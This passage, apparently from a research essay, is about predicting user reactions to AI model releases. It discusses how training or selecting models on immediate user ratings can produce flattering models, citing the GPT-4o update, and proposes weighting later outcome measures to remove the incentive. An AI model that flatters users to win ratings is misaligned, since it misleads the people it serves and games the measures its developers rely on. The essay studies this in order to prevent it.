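Many of these entries are inferences, partly because developers rarely publish what they tested before a bad launch. It is also easy to choose the right test once everyone knows what went wrong. In a fairer trial, a developer would publish its forecast of the reaction before each release. OpenAI's researchers came close to this with GPT-5.4. They registered forecasts of misbehaviour before the release, then revised them afterwards but before looking at the results.

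### Would this encourage flattery?

A developer that can predict first reactions can also optimise for them, and may end up with a flattering model because people often like being flattered. For example, OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings and then released it partly because users liked it. Keeping the ratings out of training would not completely remove the problem. If a developer makes 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best first reactions, it may still select the most flattering one.

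One remedy is to measure later judgments and the results of people's work too. Suppose that flattery raises a model's immediate rating by b points and lowers its score for results by c points. If immediate ratings have a weight of λ in the total and results have a weight of 1 − λ, flattery pays only when

λb > (1 − λ)c.

If b and c are equal, flattery no longer raises the total once results count for at least half of it. This holds only if flattery does not also distort the measurement of results. Checking whether a program runs correctly a month later is fairly safe from that distortion, more so than asking users whether the model helped them.

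Later judgments can also be misleading, because unhappy users may have left by then. Awan and colleagues propose following the same users for 6 to 12 months, which would help researchers account for those who leave. Balepur and colleagues also suggest longer studies, along with measures such as how long a task takes and which references people open.

A year is too long to wait before every release, but a developer could use past releases to learn which early measurements predict later satisfaction, then rely on those. Even a short delay may help. In the GPT-4o case, the A/B test ratings looked good, but the problem was obvious after a weekend of wider use.

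A forecast of a bad reaction is not always a reason to change the model. OpenAI had good reason to make GPT-5 less flattering than GPT-4o, even though some users would dislike the result. An accurate forecast could still have led OpenAI to explain the change in advance, keep the new model friendly, and leave GPT-4o available while people got used to it.
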